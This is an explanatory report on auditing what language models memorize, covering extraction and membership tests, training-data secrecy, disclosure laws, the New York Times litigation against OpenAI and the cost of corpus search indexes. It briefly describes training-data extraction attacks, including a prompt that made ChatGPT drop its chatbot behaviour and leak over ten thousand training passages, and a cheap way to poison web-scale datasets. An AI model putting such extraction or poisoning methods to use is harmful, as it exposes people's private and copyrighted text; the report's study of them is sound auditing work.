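# Auditing what a language model has memorized when its training data is private or too large to search

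## What a memorization audit asks and what access it needs

A memorization audit checks whether a language model has stored particular passages of the text it was trained on, and whether anyone can extract them. A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer splits an enormous body of writing, called the training data or corpus, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The developer then adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Most of what the weights store is general, such as spelling, grammar and widely repeated facts. For some passages, though, the model gives the original words such high probabilities that it continues with them when given the opening.

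In this report, memorization means that a model gives a specific training text a much higher probability than its general command of language would explain. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which would include OpenAI's GPT-2 completing a San Francisco street address with 94107, a correct zip code for the city. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), the first study to pull training text out of a large language model, excludes such cases and looks for text tied to a handful of documents. The text the researchers found included one person's full name, address, email and phone number.

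### Why anyone checks

Developers rarely disclose their training data, but according to *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), it almost certainly includes personal information, copyrighted work and questions from published benchmarks.

The person whose contact details GPT-2 reproduced had posted them publicly for a software project. Even so, a chatbot could give the phone number to a stranger who asked about something else, and a model trained on private messages could do more harm. Benchmark questions in the training data, known as contamination, cause a different problem, because a model can then score well by recall and the score no longer measures ability.

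Copyright has made memorization audits urgent. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Most challenge the training itself, and a growing number challenge the outputs. In 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. If a model's weights contain a copy in the legal sense, duplicating the model also copies the work, even if nobody prompts the model for it. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. Memorization as computer scientists measure it differs from copying as lawyers define it. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) warns that the relation between them is still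 unclear, even though some courts already rely heavily on memorization research.

Bad measurements of memorization can be used outside research. Cooper (2026) reports in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that prospective plaintiffs wanted to cite a study whose headline figure counted matches of only five words as memorized text.

### Four questions

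Much of the confusion in this field comes from running four questions together.

The question of membership is whether a text was in the training data. The text is a member if it or a near-copy was there, and a non-member otherwise. Membership inference is deciding this from the model's behaviour, without looking at the corpus.

A memorization audit tests whether the model has memorized a given text. Knowing that the text was in the training data does not settle this, because most training text leaves no detectable trace. A successful membership inference shows that the model has kept something about the text, but, as Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) point out in *SoK*, it does not show what the model kept.

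Extraction means getting a memorized training text out of the model by prompting, word for word or nearly so. A model can memorize far more text than anyone can practically extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured this gap for *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights Meta has released. They cut the novel into overlapping passages and computed how probable the model made each passage's true continuation. They counted a passage as memorized if its probability was higher than that of every original passage in a later novel by the same author, published after the model's training ended. The model had memorized 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% would reliably come out verbatim within 100,000 tries. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries, or nearly seven times the age of the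 universe at a thousand tries a second.

An audit can estimate how much a model has memorized in total, but the result depends on how many queries the auditor makes. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that Pythia 1.4B at first emitted more distinct training text than the larger GPT-Neo 6B, but that the order reversed with enough further queries.

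A genuine extraction implies memorization, and memorization implies membership, since no model can memorize what it never trained on. Neither step works backwards.

### Prompting with the true opening, and without it

Nasr and colleagues also supplied the two definitions that most later work relies on. Suppose a training passage consists of a prefix p followed by a suffix x. The passage is discoverably memorized if the model produces x when given p, a definition that suits an auditor who already has the text. It is extractably memorized if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt of any kind that makes the model produce x.

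For some years the two measures seemed to give very different results. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted a 6-billion-parameter model with true prefixes and found that it had memorized at least 1% of its corpus, whereas the GPT-2 attack had confirmed only 600 memorized passages. Most of the gap arose because the GPT-2 team had checked each suspicious output by searching the web by hand. Nasr and colleagues instead prompted nine open models with five-token excerpts from Wikipedia and used software to match the output against the real training sets. They extracted between about 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token training sequences from each model.

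Papers use different names for the same idea, which can mislead readers who compare them. The 2022 study uses "extractable with k tokens of context" for text that Nasr and colleagues call discoverable, and *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a 2025 survey, uses "k-extractable".

The standard test of discoverable memorization splits 100 tokens of a text into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token target. The auditor gives the model the prefix, has it generate 50 tokens by always choosing the most probable next one (greedy decoding), and compares the output with the target. Fifty tokens is roughly 37 English words. Nasr and colleagues chose that length by doubling 25, after finding that news articles written after the training sets were compiled shared no run longer than 25 tokens with those sets, apart from direct quotations.

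In *How much more extraction risk do we find*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues demonstrate the test on the sentence in *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". The prefix stops at "retreated". Llama 1 13B completes the passage correctly, except that it ends with an ellipsis where the book has a period. A strict comparison scores this as a failure. Yet the exact text had a probability of 0.1431, slightly below the 0.1477 of the version with the ellipsis. If the model samples each token from the 40 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities, it produces the exact text about once in seven tries. The chance of seeing it at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − 0.1431)ⁿ, which passes 95% at n = 20.

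### Why a failed test does not clear a text

The Gatsby passage failed on one punctuation mark. Other passages fail most often because the model trained on the text but did not memorize it. In their work on calibrated thresholds, Cooper and colleagues ran the 50-token test on 5,000 Wikipedia passages known to be in the corpus of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. The model reproduced 0.74% of them. Because more than 99% of the passages in the corpus fail the test, a failure lowers the odds that a text was in the corpus by less than 1%.

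The prompt may also be too short. In the 2022 study, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test passages from the 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. They had over-sampled text that the corpus repeats, so the increase matters more than the percentages themselves. According to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), a longer prefix extracts more only where there is more memorized text to find.

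Text before the prefix can also affect the result. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) scored 50,000 web passages on three open models, with and without another document before the prefix. Adding the document moved more passages below the memorization threshold than above it. But some passages exceeded the threshold only when the document was present, so testing the prefix alone would have missed them. Nearly all the changes happened close to the threshold.

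An audit of a deployed chatbot may also miss memorized text, because the product may filter the model's output and later training as an assistant may hide what the weights hold. ChatGPT seemed to have memorized almost nothing until Nasr and colleagues found a prompt that made it stop responding like a chatbot. They then recovered more than ten thousand training passages for about $200.

### What the auditor can see

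| The auditor has | Was the text in the data? | Has the model memorized it? | Can anyone get it out? | How much in total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus alone | Yes, by search | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Corpus and weights | Yes, by search | Measurable by a fixed test | Yes, for the bare model | Estimate from a random sample |
| Weights alone | By inference | Measurable for texts in hand | Yes, for the bare model | A lower bound |
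| Token probabilities | By inference | Measurable if the interface scores supplied text | Yes, through that interface | A lower bound |
| Text only | By weaker inference, or when the text comes out | Mostly when the text comes out | Yes, for the product as sold | A loose lower bound |

Even with the model's weights and its full training corpus, an auditor may not be able to test everything. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2022 that testing every sequence of an 800-gigabyte corpus would take over 30 years on a single graphics processor, so they sampled about 50,000 sequences. An auditor with the weights but not the corpus can still compute exact probabilities, use any prompt, choose tokens by any method, and work without a filter in between. Text-only access is the least useful for measurement, but it is the only kind that shows what an ordinary user could obtain.

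Some tests need only the probability of each token in the suspect text, while others need the probability of every possible next token. Closed models such as GPT-3 do not provide the latter, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024).

Researchers use "black-box" in two senses. In the loose sense, the auditor can see the probabilities the model assigns to text. The GPT-2 study counts being able to compute the probability of any sequence as black-box access, and *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* defines the term by the ability to query token probabilities. *Gap-K%* (2026) calls the same access gray-box. In the strict sense, the auditor only sends text and gets text back, as in *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), where the attacker sees no likelihoods. The strict sense is safer to adopt, because a method that is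 black-box only in the loose sense won't work on a chatbot that returns only text.

### Counting a test's mistakes

A membership test scores each text and flags every text above some threshold. Suppose an auditor has ten texts, five known members (M) and five known non-members (N), and two tests rank them as follows, highest score first.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
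| Test A | N | M | M | M | M | M | N | N | N | N |
| Test B | M | M | M | M | N | N | N | N | N | M |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that a test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. If the auditor flags the top four under Test B, the true-positive rate is 4/5 and the false-positive rate is zero. Test A cannot flag any member without first flagging a non-member, so its true-positive rate is zero at a false-positive rate of zero.

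AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random member outscores a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ten texts make 25 member/non-member pairs. Under Test A, each of the five members outscores four non-members, so the member scores higher in 20 pairs. Under Test B, four members outscore all five non-members and the fifth outscores none, which is also 20 pairs. Both tests therefore have an AUC of 0.8, even though only Test B could support an accusation.

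Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found the same defect in a real test on an image classifier. The test was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images it ranked as most likely to be members. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. *ReCaLL* (2024), a membership test for language models, uses 1%. Measuring such low rates requires many known non-members, because with only five, the measured false-positive rate can only change in steps of 20 percentage points.

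A membership test with a low false-positive rate can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags if few of the texts tested are members. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reports an average true-positive rate of 42% at a 5% false-positive rate on commercial models, from text alone. If 100 of 1,000 texts are members, a test with those rates would flag 42 members and 45 non-members, so more than half of the flagged texts would be false positives.

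### The order of decisions

An auditor first decides what question to answer, because that determines what access is needed. A publisher can find out whether a chatbot will reproduce a novel's text by using the chatbot alone, but to learn whether the novel was in the training data, the publisher must either search that data or infer the answer. The auditor then considers how difficult it would be to search the training data or a public substitute, since a direct search can make subtler tests unnecessary. It makes sense to choose a test that the interface supports only after these two steps.

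An auditor should set the tolerable false-positive rate and choose the control texts before scoring any suspect text. The control texts are known non-members that go through the same test. Cooper and colleagues make this order a condition of their statistical guarantee, because an auditor who has already seen the result can always find a threshold that fits it. The auditor should also set the query budget, the maximum number of calls to the model, at this stage and publish it with the results, prompts, decoding method and failures. One of Cooper's complaints about the study that plaintiffs wanted to cite is that it did not report what its experiments cost.

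## Why training data stays private and who gets to see it

An auditor who can search the training data can check directly whether it contains a given text, but for most widely used models only the developer can run that search. Developers used to disclose more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five training datasets and the share of training text drawn from each. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI did not say how it had built the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

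### Reasons for secrecy

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave The Verge the competitive reason that month, saying that "training data is technology". Developers run expensive experiments to find out which sources to use, how to filter them and in what proportions to mix them, and a rival that knew those choices could skip that expense. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued California over a disclosure law in December 2025, arguing that details of its datasets are trade secrets.

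Developers seldom mention legal exposure as a reason for keeping training data private, but a list of the books in a corpus would identify authors who might sue. Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion in a case over pirated works, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

Developers do not have the right to publish some of their training data. A web corpus contains names, addresses and private disputes, and a license to train on a publisher's archive does not normally allow the developer to reprint it. An attacker could also use a public list of sources to choose where to plant text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) estimated that an attacker with $60 could have bought enough expired web domains to replace 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public dataset of image links.

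When training data is private, authors cannot license or object to uses of their work that they don't know about, and outsiders cannot check a benchmark for contamination. Competition, privacy and security are good reasons not to publish a whole corpus, but they are much weaker reasons for refusing to tell an author whether a particular article is in it, because the answer would help a rival very little and the author already has the text.

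### What developers publish

Documents released with new models describe training data by category. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 lists public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. An auditor can learn from this list that the corpus is large and mixed, but not whether it contains a particular text.

Court papers give more detail about training data. In *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI describes a filtered version of Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of billions of web pages, and datasets it built from other websites. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that, according to the publishers' brief, OpenAI also obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which holds more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007 and is licensed for non-commercial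 research. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies fine-tuning GPT-3 on that corpus.

Google has published results from memorization tests on its open-weight models. The Gemma 3 technical report (2025) gives the rates of exact and approximate matches from the standard test. Outsiders can download Gemma 3 but cannot repeat the test, because they do not have the training passages that Google sampled.

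OpenAI's early public reply to the Times, quoted in Jane Friedman's *OpenAI hits back at the New York Times*, called memorization "a rare failure of the learning process" that is more common for text repeated across many websites. The company was also measuring memorization internally. In a motion, News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers suing OpenAI, describe an effort called Project Giraffe. By their account, OpenAI built tools that searched its training data for Times articles, estimated how likely the models were to reproduce each one, and kept the most likely ones for testing. OpenAI then ran evaluations in 2023 and 2024. Most of the details, including the results, are redacted in the public version of the motion.

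### Models with public corpora

A few models come with all their training data. In 2023, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Pythia, a family of 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It trained them on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes from 22 sources, or on a version with duplicates removed. All the models saw their data in the same order, and EleutherAI saved 154 snapshots of each one during training. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is equally open and includes larger models. OLMo 2 32B, which Cooper and colleagues used for the Wikipedia test described above, trained on about six trillion tokens.

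Most controlled experiments use models with public training data, such as Pythia, because researchers can check which texts were in it. Measuring a false-positive rate requires texts that were certainly not in the training data, and researchers need the complete corpus to be certain. With Pythia, they can also count how many copies of a passage the model was trained on, find when in training those copies appeared, and check the snapshots before and after. For a closed model, researchers usually have to guess. They assume that famous old texts were in the training data and that texts published after training were not, so a test can succeed merely by distinguishing old writing from new.

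Open models differ from commercial ones in ways that affect memorization. They are smaller, and Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models in the same family memorize more. Their training data includes no licensed archives and few private conversations, and they lack the output filters of a commercial product. Open training sets also increasingly lack copyrighted books. The Pile originally included Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but its host took it down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Developers who publish their corpora now have good reason to avoid such material, so the newest open models are the least useful for studying the kind of text that most copyright plaintiffs ask about. A test that works on Pythia may still work on a commercial model, but auditors can only assume what its error rates are there.

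### Disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the template that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a provider gives the size of its training data in broad ranges, and the highest range for text is more than 10 trillion tokens. The provider names the large public datasets it used and says whether it licensed private ones, used customers' data or generated synthetic text. It lists the top 10% of domains its own crawlers collected from, measured by amount of content. It also describes how it handled copyright opt-outs and illegal material. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

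An auditor can't use a summary that lists only 10% of domains to check whether a model was trained on a particular passage. If a newspaper's domain is listed, the developer may still have collected only some of its pages, or discarded some as duplicates or low-quality text. If the domain isn't listed, the passage may still have been in the training data, because the domain may be among the other 90% or another site may have copied the article. Naming a dataset such as Common Crawl doesn't settle the question either, because the developer may have removed parts of it. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI says it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains.

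California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind their generative AI systems. It must cover the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the collection dates, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. Like the EU summary, this summary can give a publisher reason to pursue a complaint, but it doesn't show that a model trained on a particular article.

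### Inspection by court order

Courts can make a developer show its training data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers followed. Judge Sidney Stein now hears the cases together in Manhattan, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang manages the exchange of evidence. Much of what is public about the inspection of OpenAI's data is one side's account, from the publishers' July 2026 motion asking Stein to penalize OpenAI.

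According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search its training datasets efficiently. It instead offered a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data on OpenAI's laptops. The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said that OpenAI declined to install some of their software and that its engineers erased their programs and search results from one machine. The two sides then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run. The publishers say that in April 2026, OpenAI's own witness testified that the company had had search tools all along. OpenAI had earlier said that the Giraffe tool did not do what the publishers were asking for.

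The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million articles, and according to PPC Land, OpenAI says the publishers' experts contend after the inspection that 6.3 million of these were used in training. Even with the whole corpus, an auditor has to set a threshold for what counts as the same article, as these experts did, because web copies can include menus and corrections or lack paragraphs. The Times and the Daily News group ask for judgment only where 80% of an article's three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. They leave weaker matches to a jury.

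### The disputed figure of 0.00012%

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles for its users. In its September 2026 motion, OpenAI reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction. That is about one instance for every 830,000 conversations.

The numerator counts only word-for-word copies of these publishers' articles, while the denominator of 20 million includes every recipe, essay and coding question in the sample. The figure therefore depends heavily on what people ask ChatGPT about. If everyone stopped asking about news, it would fall even though the model's weights had not changed.

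OpenAI sets this figure beside the results of several other studies:

| Whose experts | What they did | Result, as OpenAI reports it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Searched 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim matches (0.00012%) |
| The Times and Daily News | Searched conversations | 0.00011% |
| Ziff Davis | Searched conversations | 0.00002% |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Searched conversations | 0.000008% |
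| The Intercept | Searched conversations | 0.000002% |
| OpenAI | Prompted models about 710 random articles, with over 68,000 outputs | No matches |
| OpenAI | Sent over 9,400 adversarial prompts about 19 articles | 2.3% of the text on average |
| The Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | Sent over 250 million prompts, using non-public models and special settings | Part of fewer than 2.6% of articles, and under 4.4% of each on average |

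The search rates cannot all refer to the same set of conversations. The Intercept's rate, applied to 20 million conversations, would give less than half a match, so its expert must have used a larger pool. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs from before it installed a filter against regurgitation. That would bring the total to 108 million. According to PPC Land, the two sides' opening expert reports identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million conversations, or about 0.00006%.

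The longest verbatim passages the experts identified were 29 and 43 words long, and the 29-word passage would have been too short to count in the standard 50-token test. OpenAI gave an even lower figure for books, telling the court that at most 0.00007% of logs reproduced text from the authors' books, typically a few dozen words, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026).

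The publishers object to the sample. They had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted 20 million as a first step. They say OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations since the suit began, some of them after Wang ordered the company to preserve them. OpenAI replaced more than a million conversations in the sample because the originals were gone, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. The publishers put the replacements at 10% of the sample. OpenAI's first version of the sample contained 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but the publishers say the remaining ones still hampered their searches.

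They want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. The replacements alone could not have changed the figure much. If the missing tenth had contained reproduced articles ten times as often as the rest, the true rate would be about double, still far below one in 100,000. The wider deletions are harder to assess because nobody can examine what was deleted.

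The publishers complain in particular that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched web pages before answering. That shortage may matter a great deal for copyright, but it matters less for measuring memorization, because a model that copies from a page it has just opened is not recalling its training data.

OpenAI argues that the figure reflects how people really use ChatGPT, and says it trains its models to refuse requests for old articles. Judging models by real use has some outside support from *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), which was filed in support of neither side. Sag argues that a court weighing whether training transforms the original works should look at outputs "under realistic conditions".

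For a memorization audit, the prompting experiments are more relevant. The publishers' experts extracted part of fewer than 2.6% of the 10.8 million articles, or fewer than about 280,000. The actual number may be much lower, since OpenAI gives only an upper limit. OpenAI found no matches for 710 random articles, but this result also gives only an upper limit. The true share of articles that its prompts could draw out could still be as high as 0.4%, at the 95% confidence level. OpenAI also used ordinary prompts about the articles, which are a poor way to find memorized text.

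The 0.00012% figure is therefore reasonable evidence that verbatim copying of these articles was rare in the conversations OpenAI kept, but it is very weak evidence of how much of the articles its models had memorized. Stein had not ruled on fair use by November 11, 2026, when Hendrix (2026) wrote in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein would take up the question soon. According to PPC Land, the publishers are withholding their claims about OpenAI's outputs until Stein decides on the penalties.

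### Searching a corpus without receiving it

A developer could let auditors check whether specific texts are in its training data without giving them the data. If the auditors were also allowed to run the standard memorization test on the model, they could determine whether it had memorized those texts.

A secure room gives the auditor the most freedom, because the auditor writes the searches and can look at near-matches. But the auditor still has to trust that the data in the room is complete and is what the model was trained on. The New York sandbox also shows that it matters who controls the machines. An independent host, with software agreed in advance and a log neither side can edit, would remove most of the causes of the disputes there.

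A search service lets an auditor submit a passage and learn whether the corpus contains it. The developer would have to pay for a search index, but it could answer thousands of authors without having any of them inspect the data in person. It would have to limit the answers, because a user could copy the corpus piece by piece if the service returned the text around each match. A reply of yes or no, with the length of the longest match, would reveal much less.

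If the developer runs the service itself, the auditor has to trust its negative answers. The New York court would not rely on OpenAI's word for chat logs. OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and produce the ones involving the publishers, but Wang rejected this and Stein upheld her decision, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. National Law Review explains that Wang also considered even logs without copied articles relevant to fair use, because they could bear on ChatGPT's effect on the market.

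A trusted third party could hold the index instead. The auditor's queries could then include passages whose status is already known, such as pages from a public dataset the developer admits using and newly written paragraphs. Wrong answers on these passages would show that the index is broken, but this test wouldn't detect whether the developer had left out an embarrassing source before delivering the data.

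Cryptography can reduce the risk that a developer changes its record of the corpus after releasing a model. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of every document and combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single value remains. It publishes that value when it releases the model. Changing any document would change the value, so the developer cannot quietly remove a book after being sued. To prove that a document is in a corpus of a billion documents, it needs to reveal only about 30 fingerprints. If it sorted the fingerprints before combining them, it can also prove that a document is absent by showing the two neighboring fingerprints between which the missing one would fall.

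Changing a single comma changes a fingerprint completely, so this method misses near-copies unless the developer also fingerprints short overlapping passages, which makes the list far longer. The published value also doesn't show that the model trained on that corpus and nothing else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check for this. The developer keeps its training code, the order of the data and regular snapshots of the weights. A verifier reruns selected stretches of training to see whether they lead from one snapshot to the next, and tests each snapshot for the temporary overfitting that models show on recently seen data. Because the verifier has to see the data, everyone else has to trust its report.

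Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid this, because they let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. The obstacle is the time needed to generate the proofs. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), proving one training step took 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million parameters, and a large language model has thousands of times as many.

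## What it costs to search a training corpus

An auditor who has the corpus can check whether it contains a passage by looking up the text, which needs only ordinary processors and disks. Checking whether the model has memorized the passage requires running the model, usually on graphics processors (GPUs). Both checks are cheap for a single novel, but for a whole corpus the first costs thousands of dollars and the second can cost millions.

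### Reading everything

The simplest search reads the whole corpus and compares every position with the passage, so the time it takes is proportional to the size of the corpus. Suppose the corpus has 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta reported for its Llama 3.1 models. English web text averages just under five bytes per token, so the corpus takes up about 72 terabytes (TB). In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested their search system on cloud disks that deliver at most 1.2 gigabytes per second. At that rate, one pass takes nearly 17 hours.

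That is acceptable for an auditor with a fixed list of texts. Even old search programs, such as the Unix tool fgrep, can look for many strings in a single pass, so searching for a thousand passages takes little longer than searching for one, provided the processors keep up with the disk. A large cloud machine rents for about $13 an hour, so the whole pass costs a little over $200. For a one-off audit, this is cheaper than building any index.

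An auditor has to read all 72 TB again for each follow-up search, whether to try a different wording after a partial match or to check something the model has just written.

### Sorting the corpus in advance

An index makes it possible to search a corpus without rereading it. A suffix is the part of a text from a given position to the end, so there is one suffix for each position. A suffix array lists where each suffix starts, with the suffixes in alphabetical order. The table shows the suffix array for "banana", with a $ that marks the end and sorts before every letter.

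| Row | Starts at letter | Suffix | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | $ | a |
| 2 | 6 | a$ | n |
| 3 | 4 | ana$ | n |
| 4 | 2 | anana$ | b |
| 5 | 1 | banana$ | $ |
| 6 | 5 | na$ | a |
| 7 | 3 | nana$ | a |

The suffix array is just the column of starting positions: 7, 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. To find "ana", a program compares it with the suffix in the middle row, discards the half of the table that cannot contain the first match, and repeats this on what remains. A second such search finds the last match. The matches fill every row from the first to the last, here rows 3 and 4, so "ana" occurs twice, starting at letters 4 and 2.

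Each comparison halves the part of the table left to search, so a corpus of a trillion tokens takes about 40 comparisons and one of 15 trillion takes about 44. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) used this method to count any phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens in under 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was. The index takes 7 bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the suffix array. Building it took about two days on one machine with 128 processors. The index stays on disk during a search, so the machine answering queries does not need a very large memory.

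A year earlier, in *Koala*, Vu, He and colleagues (2023) had considered ordinary suffix arrays impractical for large data. They built a compressed version for the public part of the training data for OPT, an earlier Meta model. Indexing about 675 gigabytes of text took a little over six days on a single processor core.

GPUs have since made the sorting much faster. *Cascade* (Khan and Pandey, 2026) indexed the 238 billion tokens of the Pile in 37 minutes on one server, and another corpus of 198 billion tokens in 23 minutes. At those rates, indexing 15 trillion tokens would take between 29 and 39 hours. The server's memory limits each index to about 420 billion tokens, so a corpus of that size would need 36 indexes, and every query would have to search them all. Speed matters to a developer because any change to the corpus or the tokenizer requires rebuilding the index.

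### A smaller index that takes longer to search

An FM-index, which biologists use to search genomes, takes far less space. It stores the last column of the table, "annb$aa", along with a small sample of the suffix array. That column holds every letter of the word in a scrambled but recoverable order, so the index does not need a separate copy of the text.

The search relies on a property of the sorted table. The rows that come after a given letter are in the same order as the rows that begin with that letter, because both follow the order of the text after it. The second "a" in the last column is therefore the "a" at the start of the second row that begins with "a". A program searches for "ana" from its last letter to its first:

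1. The rows that begin with "a" are 2, 3 and 4.
2. The letters before those rows are n, n and b. The two n's are the first and second in the column, so they lead to the first and second rows that begin with "n". These are rows 6 and 7, and both begin with "na".
3. The letters before rows 6 and 7 are both a's, the second and third in the column. They lead to the second and third rows that begin with "a", which are rows 3 and 4. There are two matches.

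This gives the number of matches but not their positions. To locate a match, the program steps backwards through the text one letter at a time until it reaches a row whose position the index stores. Infini-gram mini stores every 32nd position, so this can take up to 32 steps, each with its own disk reads. To show the surrounding text, the program has to rebuild it letter by letter in the same way.

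The index built by Xu and colleagues takes 44% as much space as the text. They indexed 45.6 TB: the Pile, the filtered web corpus DCLM-baseline, and three monthly releases of Common Crawl. This took 49.8 node-days, where a node-day is one day of work by a 128-processor machine. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about 1,000 TB, would take 1,200 node-days.

Queries took seconds instead of milliseconds. Counting a string of 200 bytes, about the length of the 50-token target in the standard memorization test, took 2.8 seconds on one 9 TB crawl and 5.7 seconds on the 17 TB of DCLM-baseline. Counting a string of 1,000 bytes took 8 seconds on the crawl and 25 seconds on DCLM-baseline. Retrieving 3,000 bytes of a matching document took up to 4.5 seconds. An auditor could still check a thousand 50-token passages against DCLM-baseline in about an hour and a half.

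Much of that delay comes from the disks. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) ran infini-gram mini over 273 billion tokens on faster drives, and 95% of short queries finished within 0.15 seconds. Their own system answered the same kind of exact query over 1.4 trillion tokens in a third of a millisecond, because it keeps a coarse guide to the index in memory and usually reads the disk only once.

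### The bill for 15 trillion tokens

SoftMatcha 2 took 53.8 hours to index those 1.4 trillion tokens and used 21.6 TB, including the text. On the same machine, infini-gram took 61.2 hours. Amazon has listed that machine at about $11 an hour in its Virginia region, and one with the 2 TB of memory that Xu and colleagues used at about $13. Google has listed suitable solid-state disks at $0.10 per gigabyte per month. If time and space grow in proportion to the corpus, 15 trillion tokens would cost roughly this much:

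| System | Index size | Machine time | Cost to build | Disk, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | 105 TB | 27 node-days | $7,000 | $10,500 |
| infini-gram mini | 32 TB | 79 node-days | $25,000 | $3,200 |
| SoftMatcha 2 | 231 TB | 24 node-days | $6,300 | $23,000 |

Storing an index soon costs more than building it. Infini-gram mini is the most expensive to build, but it becomes cheaper overall than infini-gram after about two and a half months. For an auditor who needs the index for only a week, infini-gram is cheaper.

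A real project suggests that the estimate for infini-gram is a little too low. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that indexing the roughly 6 trillion training tokens of OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, took 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours and produced a 52 TB index. At the same rate, an index of 15 trillion tokens would take about twice the machine time in the table and cost $13,000 to $15,000 to build.

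Processing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 node-days, or about $375,000 at $13 an hour, and the disks would cost another $44,000 a month. But developers select their training data from Common Crawl, and an auditor of one model needs only what its developer selected.

### What an exact search misses

An exact search misses passages that differ from the query by even a comma. In the 1.4 trillion tokens that Yoneda and colleagues indexed, "olympics gold medalist" occurs 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" occurs 95,816 times. An exact search for the first phrase finds no occurrences of the second. Web copies of an article also differ in quotation marks, line breaks and spelling.

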